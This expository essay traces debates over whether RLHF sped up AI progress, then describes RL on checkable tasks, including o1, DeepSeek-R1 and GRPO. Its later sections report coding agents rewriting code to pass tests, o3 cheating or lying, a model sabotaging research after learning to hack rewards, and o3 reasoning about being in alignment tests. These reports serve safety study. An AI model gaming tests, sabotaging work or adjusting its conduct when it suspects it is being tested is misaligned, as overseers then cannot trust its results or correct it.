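ChatGPT's success led safety researchers to argue about their own part in it. If RLHF had turned a language model into a product that millions of people wanted, the people who developed it for safety might have hastened the systems they feared. Most of the argument took place on web forums in late 2022 and early 2023. Participants often measured the damage by how much RLHF might have shortened "timelines", the time left until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

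### Several questions at once

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, thought that people asking whether RLHF was "a promising alignment strategy" or "just capabilities research" were mixing up several questions. In late 2022 he listed about ten of them and answered each.

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Would RLHF with unaided human judges make a powerful AI safe? | Probably not |
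| Could RLHF be part of a workable plan? | Very likely |
| Did the first papers do any good? | Some |
| Has the work done great harm by speeding up AI? | Unsure, but a notable speed-up is quite plausible |
| Should people now work on making RLHF more efficient? | He normally advised against it |
| Should people work on oversight methods that build on RLHF? | Yes |
| Is RLHF more dangerous than other ways of making a model useful? | Probably not |

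The first two answers differ because they concern different kinds of RLHF. The first was about RLHF with unaided judges, where Shlegeris shared Christiano's worries that people may misjudge a system's actions and that a system may behave well until it can seize power. In the second, he used "RLHF" for any fine-tuning on an overseer's evaluations, even when AI assistants help the overseer. He expected good plans to include it, much as they would include backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust a network's numbers, but he wouldn't call either an alignment plan.

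His advice against improving RLHF follows from the same distinction. Suppose a safe training method needed judgements from a small team of excellent labellers. It would be practical if RLHF required thousands of labels but hopeless if it required millions. Making RLHF more efficient could therefore matter a great deal for safety, but it could also bring AGI closer. Shlegeris thought such research probably helped alignment on balance, but that people should do it privately or at least not promote the results.

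One reader objected that Shlegeris had argued carefully for his least controversial answers but barely defended the most important one, his support for methods built on RLHF. Shlegeris replied that people did confuse the questions, and that some disputed even the answers the reader found obvious. He did not try to estimate how large the speed-up had been, but Christiano and one of his critics did a few weeks later.

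### Christiano's defence

In early 2023, Christiano published a justification of the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He first argued that a field has to implement basic solutions before it can make progress on harder problems. Warnings that RLHF will eventually fail in some subtle way won't persuade many people if nobody has built it, especially while existing models misbehave in simpler ways. Building it also teaches researchers what is practical. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, although some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the human raters.

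He also thought the work had done little to speed up AI. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field, they weren't trying to accelerate it, and adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns. Companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In the meantime, he wrote, imitation learning worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious faults by cruder means.

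He thought that even a successful delay would have had a downside. If developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what language models could do, and investment would rise faster when they found out. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because a world that has spent less has more room to scale up suddenly. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so an extra year early on would be worth less than a year near the end. A reader replied that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush, and doubted that more advanced AI would favour safety, since reckless people could use it too.

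If others would have built RLHF anyway, as defenders of the research claim, then safety researchers deserve little blame for the harm but also little credit for the benefit. One commenter argued to Christiano that the work was therefore either neutral or harmful. Christiano replied that nearly everything in science would happen eventually, and that most contributions matter because they make something happen sooner or in a better form. Safety researchers gained an early start on the problems that come after RLHF, while companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became profitable.

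That reply works only if the early start was useful, and Christiano granted that doubt about this was the objection he found most compelling. Much of the follow-up research had not worked well on models as capable as GPT-3 and seemed to have begun working only on later ones. He had expected debate and methods that split up questions to show interesting results on "Curie", one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and had underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers might therefore have done better to work on approaches suited to small models until other people built RLHF.

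### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, was baffled that Christiano called RLHF unimportant to profits just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said offensive or controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers fine control over this. He also believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

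Habryka said he had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. RLHF researchers had answered that if the obstacle were so large, people who wanted more capable products would already be working on it. He recalled hearing a version of this from Christiano but said he might be misremembering. Christiano said his position had always been that someone would develop RLHF sooner or later and that doing so early was valuable.

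Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF training anyway. Habryka pointed out that no capability-focused company had set up its own in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that a team under John Schulman had probably built ChatGPT. He argued that Schulman, an RL specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, would have done this or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had forcefully argued that the work would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

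Neither man could point to a company that had developed RLHF without any influence from OpenAI's safety researchers, or to one that had tried to do without RLHF and failed. Rival teams may have been absent because only safety researchers saw the method's value, or because OpenAI developed it before others had a reason to start.

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability research. Christiano thought this totally unreasonable. He listed other influences on investment, including GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, Google's decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and good graphics processors. He argued that if each got credit on Habryka's scale, the effects would add up to far more than the variation they were meant to explain.

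Habryka then worked through an estimate. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this total varied by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products succeeded:

$$0.5\times0.5\times\$200\text{ billion}=\$50\text{ billion},\qquad 0.5\times0.5\times\$500\text{ billion}=\$125\text{ billion}$$

An effect of $10 billion would be 20 per cent of the first amount or 8 per cent of the second. Habryka thought that was plausible for the biggest AI product of the past few years.

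The disagreement about the $10 billion then largely disappeared. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. As a share of $200 billion to $500 billion, $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept that. He also corrected his own point about adding up effects. The squares of independent effects add up, not the effects themselves, so a hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only

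$$\sqrt{100\times(\$10\text{ billion})^2}=\$100\text{ billion}$$

and not $1,000 billion. Several things can therefore each have a large effect without exceeding the variation that people observe.

Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If a company spent $50 billion a year on AI, paid an average salary of $300,000 and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries, it would need about 55,000 people. The largest technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion combined. If the whole industry spent $100 billion, Habryka's method would leave $25 billion of variation for products to explain, and ChatGPT would need to account for 40 per cent of it. Habryka had said that even 40 per cent wouldn't seem crazy to him, which suggests that the calculation constrained his answer only loosely.

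Money matters in this dispute only because it might bring AGI closer. Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in total investment would do so by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A simple model gives similar figures. If investment grows by a fraction g each year, a permanent increase by a fraction x puts it ahead of its old path by

$$\Delta t=\frac{\log(1+x)}{\log(1+g)}\ \text{years}$$

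If investment doubles every year, g is 1, so a 2 per cent increase gains about a week and a half and a 5 per cent increase gains a little under four weeks. If investment grows by only 50 per cent a year, the same increases gain about two and a half weeks and six weeks, because slower growth takes longer to make up the difference. These estimates hold only if progress follows money exactly. Christiano mentioned diminishing returns and the importance of skilled people as reasons it might not.

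Christiano estimated that, overall, AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He thought people had badly underestimated language models and would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected money drawn in by ChatGPT to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as important. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor alone gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically.

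He was more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AGI developers, and he expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought it could make regulation easier, because large companies can afford rules that hold back smaller competitors, and because startling products might make the public want regulation.

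In February 2023, Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. The user numbers were good evidence that ChatGPT mattered, but not of how much of its success came from RLHF.

Christiano estimated his own contribution in a footnote added long after the post was published. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He thought this put him among the top hundred people who had accelerated AI in those years, but not the top ten.

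| Estimate | What it compares | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka: $10 billion | The world with and without ChatGPT | A single product can account for much of a year's change in investment |
| Christiano: 1 to 4 weeks | OpenAI releasing ChatGPT or not | The public would soon have discovered what language models could do |
| Habryka: 8 to 16 weeks | The world with and without ChatGPT | The extra money went three to five times as directly towards AGI |
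| Christiano: a few days | His own work in 2017–2020 or none | One researcher supplies a very small share of total progress |

None of these is an estimate of the effect of RLHF research as a whole. Getting one from the ChatGPT figures requires multiplying them by RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact. Habryka put that share at half or more, and half of his 8 to 16 weeks is one to two months. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. If RLHF's share was a tenth, his estimate of one to four weeks comes to less than three days. The gap between these results depends as much on RLHF's share as on the size of ChatGPT's effect, and people could try to observe that share.

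### Two attempts to isolate RLHF

OpenAI had sold two similar models that seemed to offer a test. It trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on the model-written answers that reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, appeared a few days before ChatGPT and used PPO with a reward model, the method described in the InstructGPT paper. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

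This comparison understates the importance of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from people's ratings. It mainly tests whether PPO adds much to a simpler way of using those ratings, and it doesn't fully isolate that effect. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best datasets available at the time, so the two models may have learned from different data, and commenters suspected other changes too. The InstructGPT paper's comparison of the complete method with imitation alone had better controls, but a preference in a laboratory test doesn't show how many customers a product would lose without the final stage of training.

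People in the debate didn't always know which models had been trained with RL. One critic cited another writer's work on "mode collapse", a loss of variety in a model's answers, as evidence that RLHF changes models in strange ways. A reader pointed out that the model was text-davinci-002, which had been trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than RL.

ChatGPT's conversational training and free web page also set it apart from the earlier models. One commenter noted that developers already had access to an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, which had attracted far less attention. Another had run small Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, on text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the first day. A third thought the real improvement was that ChatGPT could keep track of a longer conversation, which probably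 had nothing to do with RLHF.

The other case was the chatbot that Microsoft released for its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies to users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka saw this as the comparison he had been waiting for. If Gwern was right, a company with a strong model and a few months to prepare had used the next best alternative to RLHF and released a product that Habryka considered "economically unviable". Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for pranks and abuse, had tried for some time to make ChatGPT misbehave, with much less success.

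The case was weaker than it looked, partly because Gwern's account of the training was a guess. The Bing chatbot could also search the web, and some users published pages for it to find in order to influence its answers, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT. A commenter observed that it repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which had used RLHF. This suggested that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Habryka admitted that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that the chatbot would still fail much more seriously than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

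The two cases tested different things, which helps explain why people drew opposite conclusions from them. Comparisons between the davinci models mostly used ordinary tasks, where both gave acceptable answers. Bing's users included many who were trying to provoke it, and a company that cares about its reputation may lose more from one widely shared bad reply than it gains from a thousand slightly better ones. One participant offered what they called an uninformed guess, that RLHF might do little to improve good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. If so, both sets of observations would be correct, and Habryka's view of RLHF's commercial value would look stronger than it does from the davinci comparison. Testing this would require training the same pretrained model both ways on data of equal quality and exposing both versions to the same hostile users, and neither case came close to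 that.

### Whether RLHF was an advance in alignment

People also argued about how much RLHF helped alignment. If it didn't help at all, speeding up AI by even a few days would be hard to justify.

One critic called RLHF "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning". Ten years earlier, people had used RL as the classic example of the outer alignment problem, the problem of specifying a goal that matches what the designers want. In the critic's view, RLHF didn't solve this problem, because it gave a person a reward button without settling when to press it. In practice, companies paid contractors to think about each answer for a few seconds. The critic saw nothing new in the method, since people had trained animals with rewards long before computers existed, and considered Hibbard's 2001 proposal about as robust as RLHF.

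Yudkowsky had argued that a reward button, much like Hibbard's smile recogniser, would seem to work while the AI was weak and fail later. He added a middle stage, in which the AI is nearly as capable as its trainers and has a reason to claim that the rewards have made it moral. RLHF does not rule out this sequence, because good behaviour in the early stages would earn high ratings whatever the system's real goal was.

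A defender replied that a method can be progress without differing in principle from earlier ones. RL researchers had used game scores and other hand-written rewards, and had sometimes rewarded agents for curiosity. When an agent optimises such a reward hard in a complex setting, it soon does something nobody wanted. A reward learned from people can be optimised harder before that happens, and better feedback or debate should raise the limit further. The defender thought the important question was whether the limit would ever be high enough for an AI that could do most alignment research itself.

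The critic answered that rewards from people are as old as hand-written ones, so it was wrong to call them an improvement on what came before. That is fair as history, since Knox and Stone had trained agents from human approval in 2008 and Hibbard's plan was older still, but the defender's claim is about how the rewards perform. The critic accepted that the engineering needed to make the method work on large models was an advance of a sort, but thought it did more harm than good. The critic did regard debate as real progress.

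The defender's standard has the advantage of being measurable, as Gao and colleagues showed with their over-optimisation curves. But their experiments compared learned rewards only with one another, not with hand-written ones. They also left out human errors of judgement, so they cannot show what happens when a system's work is too difficult for people to judge.

One person preparing a talk on RLHF believed it solved 80 per cent of outer alignment and asked why the community was so split over it. This person considered the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object a very weak counterexample, because the trick was obvious in the video. The replies focused on systems whose actions have consequences too complicated for people to understand. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* collected such technical objections from many forum posts and comments, and deliberately left aside the effect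 of RLHF research on the world. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of Casper and colleagues' survey, says there had been relatively little public work to organise the method's problems, despite its popularity. Much of the earlier argument had relied on individual examples and on trust. One participant laid out the case for leaving RLHF to capability researchers, who would need it for their products anyway, but did not endorse that case because he or she was mostly deferring to other people's judgement.

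### Filtering as a safer alternative

Some critics accepted the use of human ratings but wanted to avoid RL. A developer could have a model write many answers and keep the ones that people rate highly, without changing the model. The argument is that in ordinary writing, the features that impress people tend to occur alongside the features they want. For example, a well-argued text is more likely to be true. Filtering preserves this connection, whereas RL may teach a model to produce impressive arguments whether or not they are true.

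Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small mathematical example of how this could happen. A model combines three habits. One makes an answer true and persuasive, another makes it only true, and the third makes it only persuasive. Calling their contributions a, b and c and giving each the same weight, the answer's scores are

$$\text{truth}=\frac{a+b}{3},\qquad \text{persuasiveness}=\frac{a+c}{3}$$

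If the three contributions vary independently and by the same amount, an answer that is one point more persuasive will on average be half a point more truthful. A developer who can measure only persuasiveness will therefore still get somewhat more truthful answers on average by filtering for it. But RL can change the weights. If c contributes slightly more persuasiveness than a on average, training will put all the weight on the third habit, and the truth score will fall to zero.

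Filtering can be impractical because the developer may have to generate a vast number of answers to find one as persuasive as those the RL-trained model routinely writes. Marks acknowledged that the example is a poor guide to real models. Over-optimisation occurs in practice with best-of-n sampling, a form of filtering that should be safe according to the example. Shlegeris had argued that RL with a KL penalty ideally just makes the original model's highly rated answers more likely, so it should be no worse than filtering. That conclusion does not hold in the example because its model can only shift weight between three fixed habits and cannot learn to combine truth with persuasion.

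Shlegeris also thought RLHF might be safer because it gets more useful work out of a given model than careful prompting does, so developers can reach the performance they need with a less capable model. This helps only if developers stop once they reach that performance. A company that wants the best possible product will apply RLHF to its most capable model and gain performance instead.

### What would count as alignment work

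Christiano agreed with the critics that improving RLHF did not automatically advance alignment. He wanted researchers to justify each project by naming an important failure it would help prevent. His examples included training systems to give correct answers that their overseers cannot check, and finding cases where a model appears to know something it doesn't tell its users. He also wanted researchers to produce small, controlled examples of the failures they feared most, such as an agent that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer.

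One commenter worried that even this last kind of research could advance capabilities. Suppose researchers try to train an agent that will eventually take control of its reward, but an overseer penalises it whenever it gets close. To make the experiment more realistic, they also reward the agent for exploring. It learns a lot about its surroundings without doing anything suspicious, then uses what it learned to seize the reward in a single attempt. The researchers now have an example of a dangerous failure, but they may also have shown others how to train a more capable agent. Christiano thought the risk was smaller, because researchers would produce such a failure by giving a weak system the motive to betray its overseer, which doesn't require new capabilities.

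By then some people who rejected Habryka's account of ChatGPT had also lost interest in RLHF as a safety project. One of them thought RLHF had done little to cause the race, since companies could have built a chatbot without it, but saw little value for alignment in RLHF work after the first few papers. This person would regard a new paper that halved the data RLHF needed as basically capability research.

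Shlegeris did not think RLHF with unaided judges was the worst plan. He suggested that it might be worse to train models on automated rewards, such as those from a series of mathematics problems, and hope the models turned out aligned. He added that these models' faults might be so obvious that developers would quickly return to human feedback.

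## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the return of reward hacking

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its o1 reasoning models. OpenAI had used large-scale RL to improve the models' written working, called a chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that performance rose steadily with more RL and with more computing power spent on each answer.

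RLHF had mostly made a model's existing abilities easier to use. With o1, RL seemed to let a model solve harder problems, so even a company that cared only about capability now had a reason to invest in RL. Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some ordinary language tasks.

OpenAI kept the exact details of the method private (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a detailed account of how it had trained a comparable model.

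### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek's researchers made an experimental model called R1-Zero by training a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters using RL with verifiable rewards, without supervised fine-tuning first. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its working separate from its answer. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the data because proofs are hard to check.

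The RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a cheaper relative of PPO. GRPO does without PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy and struggles to predict reward from a half-finished answer when only the complete answer gets a score. Instead, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers' rewards with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

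G is the number of answers in the group, r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The advantage A_i determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from answer i. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

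A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when few others in its group are correct. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers, and if only one is right, that answer's advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

The algorithm then adjusts the network to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\rm KL}\Big]$$

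Here w_i is the probability the network now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function limits w_i to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so there is no further gain from raising a right answer's probability beyond 1 + ε times its original value. The last term is a KL penalty with weight β.

DeepSeek set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model move far from where it started. In RLHF, the penalty protects against a reward model whose scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. The penalty was less necessary here because a program that compares the model's final number with the correct one returns the same result however strange the model's reasoning is.

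### The gains and their cost

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor. The model's reasoning also grew longer. Words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model examples of reasoning to imitate. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. Accuracy jumped after 8,200 steps, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

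The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Making the final R1 model brought the total to $294,000. These figures exclude the pretraining of the base model.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then repeated the RL with an extra reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered programming scores, a small alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable answers. After this RL stage, DeepSeek ran supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

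The final stage combined RL on checkable tasks with a version of RLHF. DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared for helpfulness. It trained a second on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
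| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good as R1 at mathematics, but it did poorly on the two tests in which another language model judges which answer is better. The last stage of R1's training improved those scores most. R1's mathematical ability therefore came mainly from checkable rewards, while much of its appeal as an assistant came from supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards.

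*DeepSeek-R1* cites InstructGPT for the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, and presents GRPO as a simpler replacement for the PPO used in that sequence. Capability researchers were building on a procedure that safety researchers had helped to establish for language models. R1-Zero used neither human comparisons nor a reward model, the two parts specific to RLHF, and PPO had itself come from capability research. DeepSeek therefore drew mainly on safety researchers' experience of running RL on large language models. Citations can show that DeepSeek knew of this work, but not how much longer R1 would have taken without it.

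### New abilities or better use of old ones

R1-Zero's scores do not settle whether RL taught the model anything new. The base model may already have been able to solve the problems occasionally, with RL making it do so reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by letting models attempt each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

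$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5 per cent of attempts. RL raises the success rate to 90 per cent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

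A model can also guess the right number after faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these hardest problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions written by its RL-trained version, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but does not enable it to find new ones.

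One possible reason is that GRPO trains on small groups of answers. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64 per cent chance of solving it within 1,024, so a test that allows that many attempts will probably count the problem as solvable. But a training group of 8 answers, the size Yue and colleagues used, will contain a correct one less than 1 per cent of the time. Training will hardly ever reinforce the solution, and the model may lose it as it concentrates on methods that work on other problems. When the researchers increased the group to 32, results over many attempts improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's.

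DeepSeek partly agrees. It says pretrained models have "substantial potential" and that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code enabled its base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out good ones. The web pages in the pretraining data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

The strongest reason for caution about these results is scale. Yue and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mostly on single questions rather than long tasks with tools. They left open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities, and suggested that agents acting over many turns might learn new strategies from experience. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much RL has added to the largest commercial models since.

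A reply from June 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argues that RL can take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model if training follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. This could plausibly work because training on easier problems first makes a group of attempts at a harder problem more likely to include a correct answer.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger one's answers, did expand what the smaller model could solve. Their example was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1. But if R1's base model already had these abilities, distillation had only transferred them from a large network to a small one.

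*AI in 2025: gestalt*, an editorial for a yearly review of AI safety research, calls the view that RL only brings out existing ability "deflationary" but adds that even if it is correct, "this isn't saying much". Reliability matters a great deal in tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. Someone with a program that checks answers could try a base model hundreds of times and keep the one success, but most work has no such program. For someone assessing danger, an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is very different from one that appears nearly every time, even if RL created neither.

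The editorial is more sceptical about how far the gains extend. It found that, after two years of attempts, it was still unclear whether RL on checkable tasks improves models on tasks without a checker. It also cites an estimate that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from RL than from supervised fine-tuning. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, whereas a model can learn from every token of an example answer.

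### Safety rules in the chain of thought

Safety researchers soon used reasoning models in their own work. In deliberative alignment, a developer teaches a model its safety rules and how to reason about them in its chain of thought, so that it can work out how a rule applies to an unfamiliar request. Earlier methods used only examples or scores to teach a model which answers its trainers preferred.

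OpenAI reported large improvements when it taught o1-preview this way. On difficult harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, o1-preview answered safely 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for GPT-4o. On a set of jailbreaks written by people, the figures were 96 and 77 per cent. o1-preview was also slightly more likely than GPT-4o to comply with harmless requests that look suspicious, which suggests that it did not get these scores by refusing almost everything.

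The comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching the rules, because the two models also differed in reasoning ability. OpenAI thought reasoning ability had itself made the model more robust. If so, alignment researchers benefited from capability research here, as Askell and colleagues had hoped to benefit from larger models.

R1 is evidence that reasoning ability alone is not enough to make a model safe. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and warned that its better reasoning could give users who got past its restrictions more workable dangerous plans. Anyone can also download the model and remove its safety training by fine-tuning it.

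The chain of thought offered a second benefit, since developers could read it for signs that a model meant to manipulate its user. OpenAI wrote that this would work only if it did not train the reasoning itself to comply with company policies or users' preferences. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative without changing what the model does. OpenAI therefore left the raw chain of thought unaltered and showed users only a summary, citing commercial reasons as well.

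These two uses conflict somewhat, because deliberative alignment shapes how a model reasons about safety, and monitoring works best if nobody has shaped the reasoning to look acceptable. OpenAI's announcement recommended both without explaining how the company kept them separate.

### Reward hacking in language models

DeepSeek had used programs to score R1-Zero's reasoning partly because it had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale RL. It still had this problem when it trained for helpfulness, where the predicted reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited the problem by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Stiennon and colleagues had measured the same over-optimisation in summaries, and it is part of why checkable tasks appeal to capability researchers.

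A program can still grade work incorrectly. Software tests check only some of what users want, and an agent that can edit files or run commands has many more ways to pass a test than a model that only writes a number. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) describes a finding by Bowen Baker and others that coding agents in production training runs changed code so that it passed its tests without doing the job. The agents planned this in their chains of thought. Gleave adds that AI companies still often encounter such cheating, despite putting a lot of effort into eliminating it.

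The boat that circled a lagoon for points had made the same kind of error, but it found its loophole by chance, whereas a language model may be able to work out from a task's description how its answer will be scored. According to *AI in 2025: gestalt*, OpenAI's o3 cheated or lied in more than 2 per cent of difficult ordinary tasks and in 44 per cent of impossible ones. The higher figure is better evidence of what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly than of its usual behaviour.

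In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic published evidence that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. According to Gleave, a model trained in environments Anthropic had used to produce coding models learned to hack its rewards and then began to misbehave in other ways. As a coding agent, it sabotaged research in a way that would make future reward hacking easier. *School of Reward Hacks*, cited in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), reports that models trained to hack harmless tasks also became misaligned more generally.

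In the AI Safety Gridworlds, an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head learned nothing about research or sabotage. A language model, however, is trained on text that describes cheating and dishonesty as kinds of conduct, so rewarding one might strengthen others that tend to appear alongside it. That would explain why reward hacking can spread to other bad behaviours, though other explanations are possible. *AI in 2025: gestalt* calls this connection the year's great safety discovery and, on balance, good news. One possible benefit is that visible cheating could warn developers of less visible faults.

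Gleave worries that coding agents could make capabilities advance faster than safety. Companies increasingly use these agents to do AI research. They can measure an agent's contribution to capabilities with benchmarks, but it is harder to tell whether an agent has done alignment research properly. If agents sabotage safety work, companies might be able to rely on them only for capability work.

Researchers have since returned to simple environments to study reward hacking under controlled conditions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the 2017 gridworlds, replacing the small agents with language models.

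### Reasoning about the test

RL on capability tasks can also change how a model behaves in safety tests. In March 2026 OpenAI, which was studying this with the deception-testing organisation Apollo Research, reported on a part of o3's RL training that came before any safety training. The researchers gave successive versions of the model alignment tests, which were scenarios designed to tempt it into lying or seeking power. The share of cases in which its chain of thought mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 per cent at the start to 20.6 per cent by the end, although the training included no alignment tests. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero.

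OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for the wider habit of reasoning about how someone might score or monitor a task. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because it also occurred in a scenario where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model's reasoning also mentioned reward more often. This is relevant to whether reward becomes a trained system's goal, although a model can write about reward without pursuing it.

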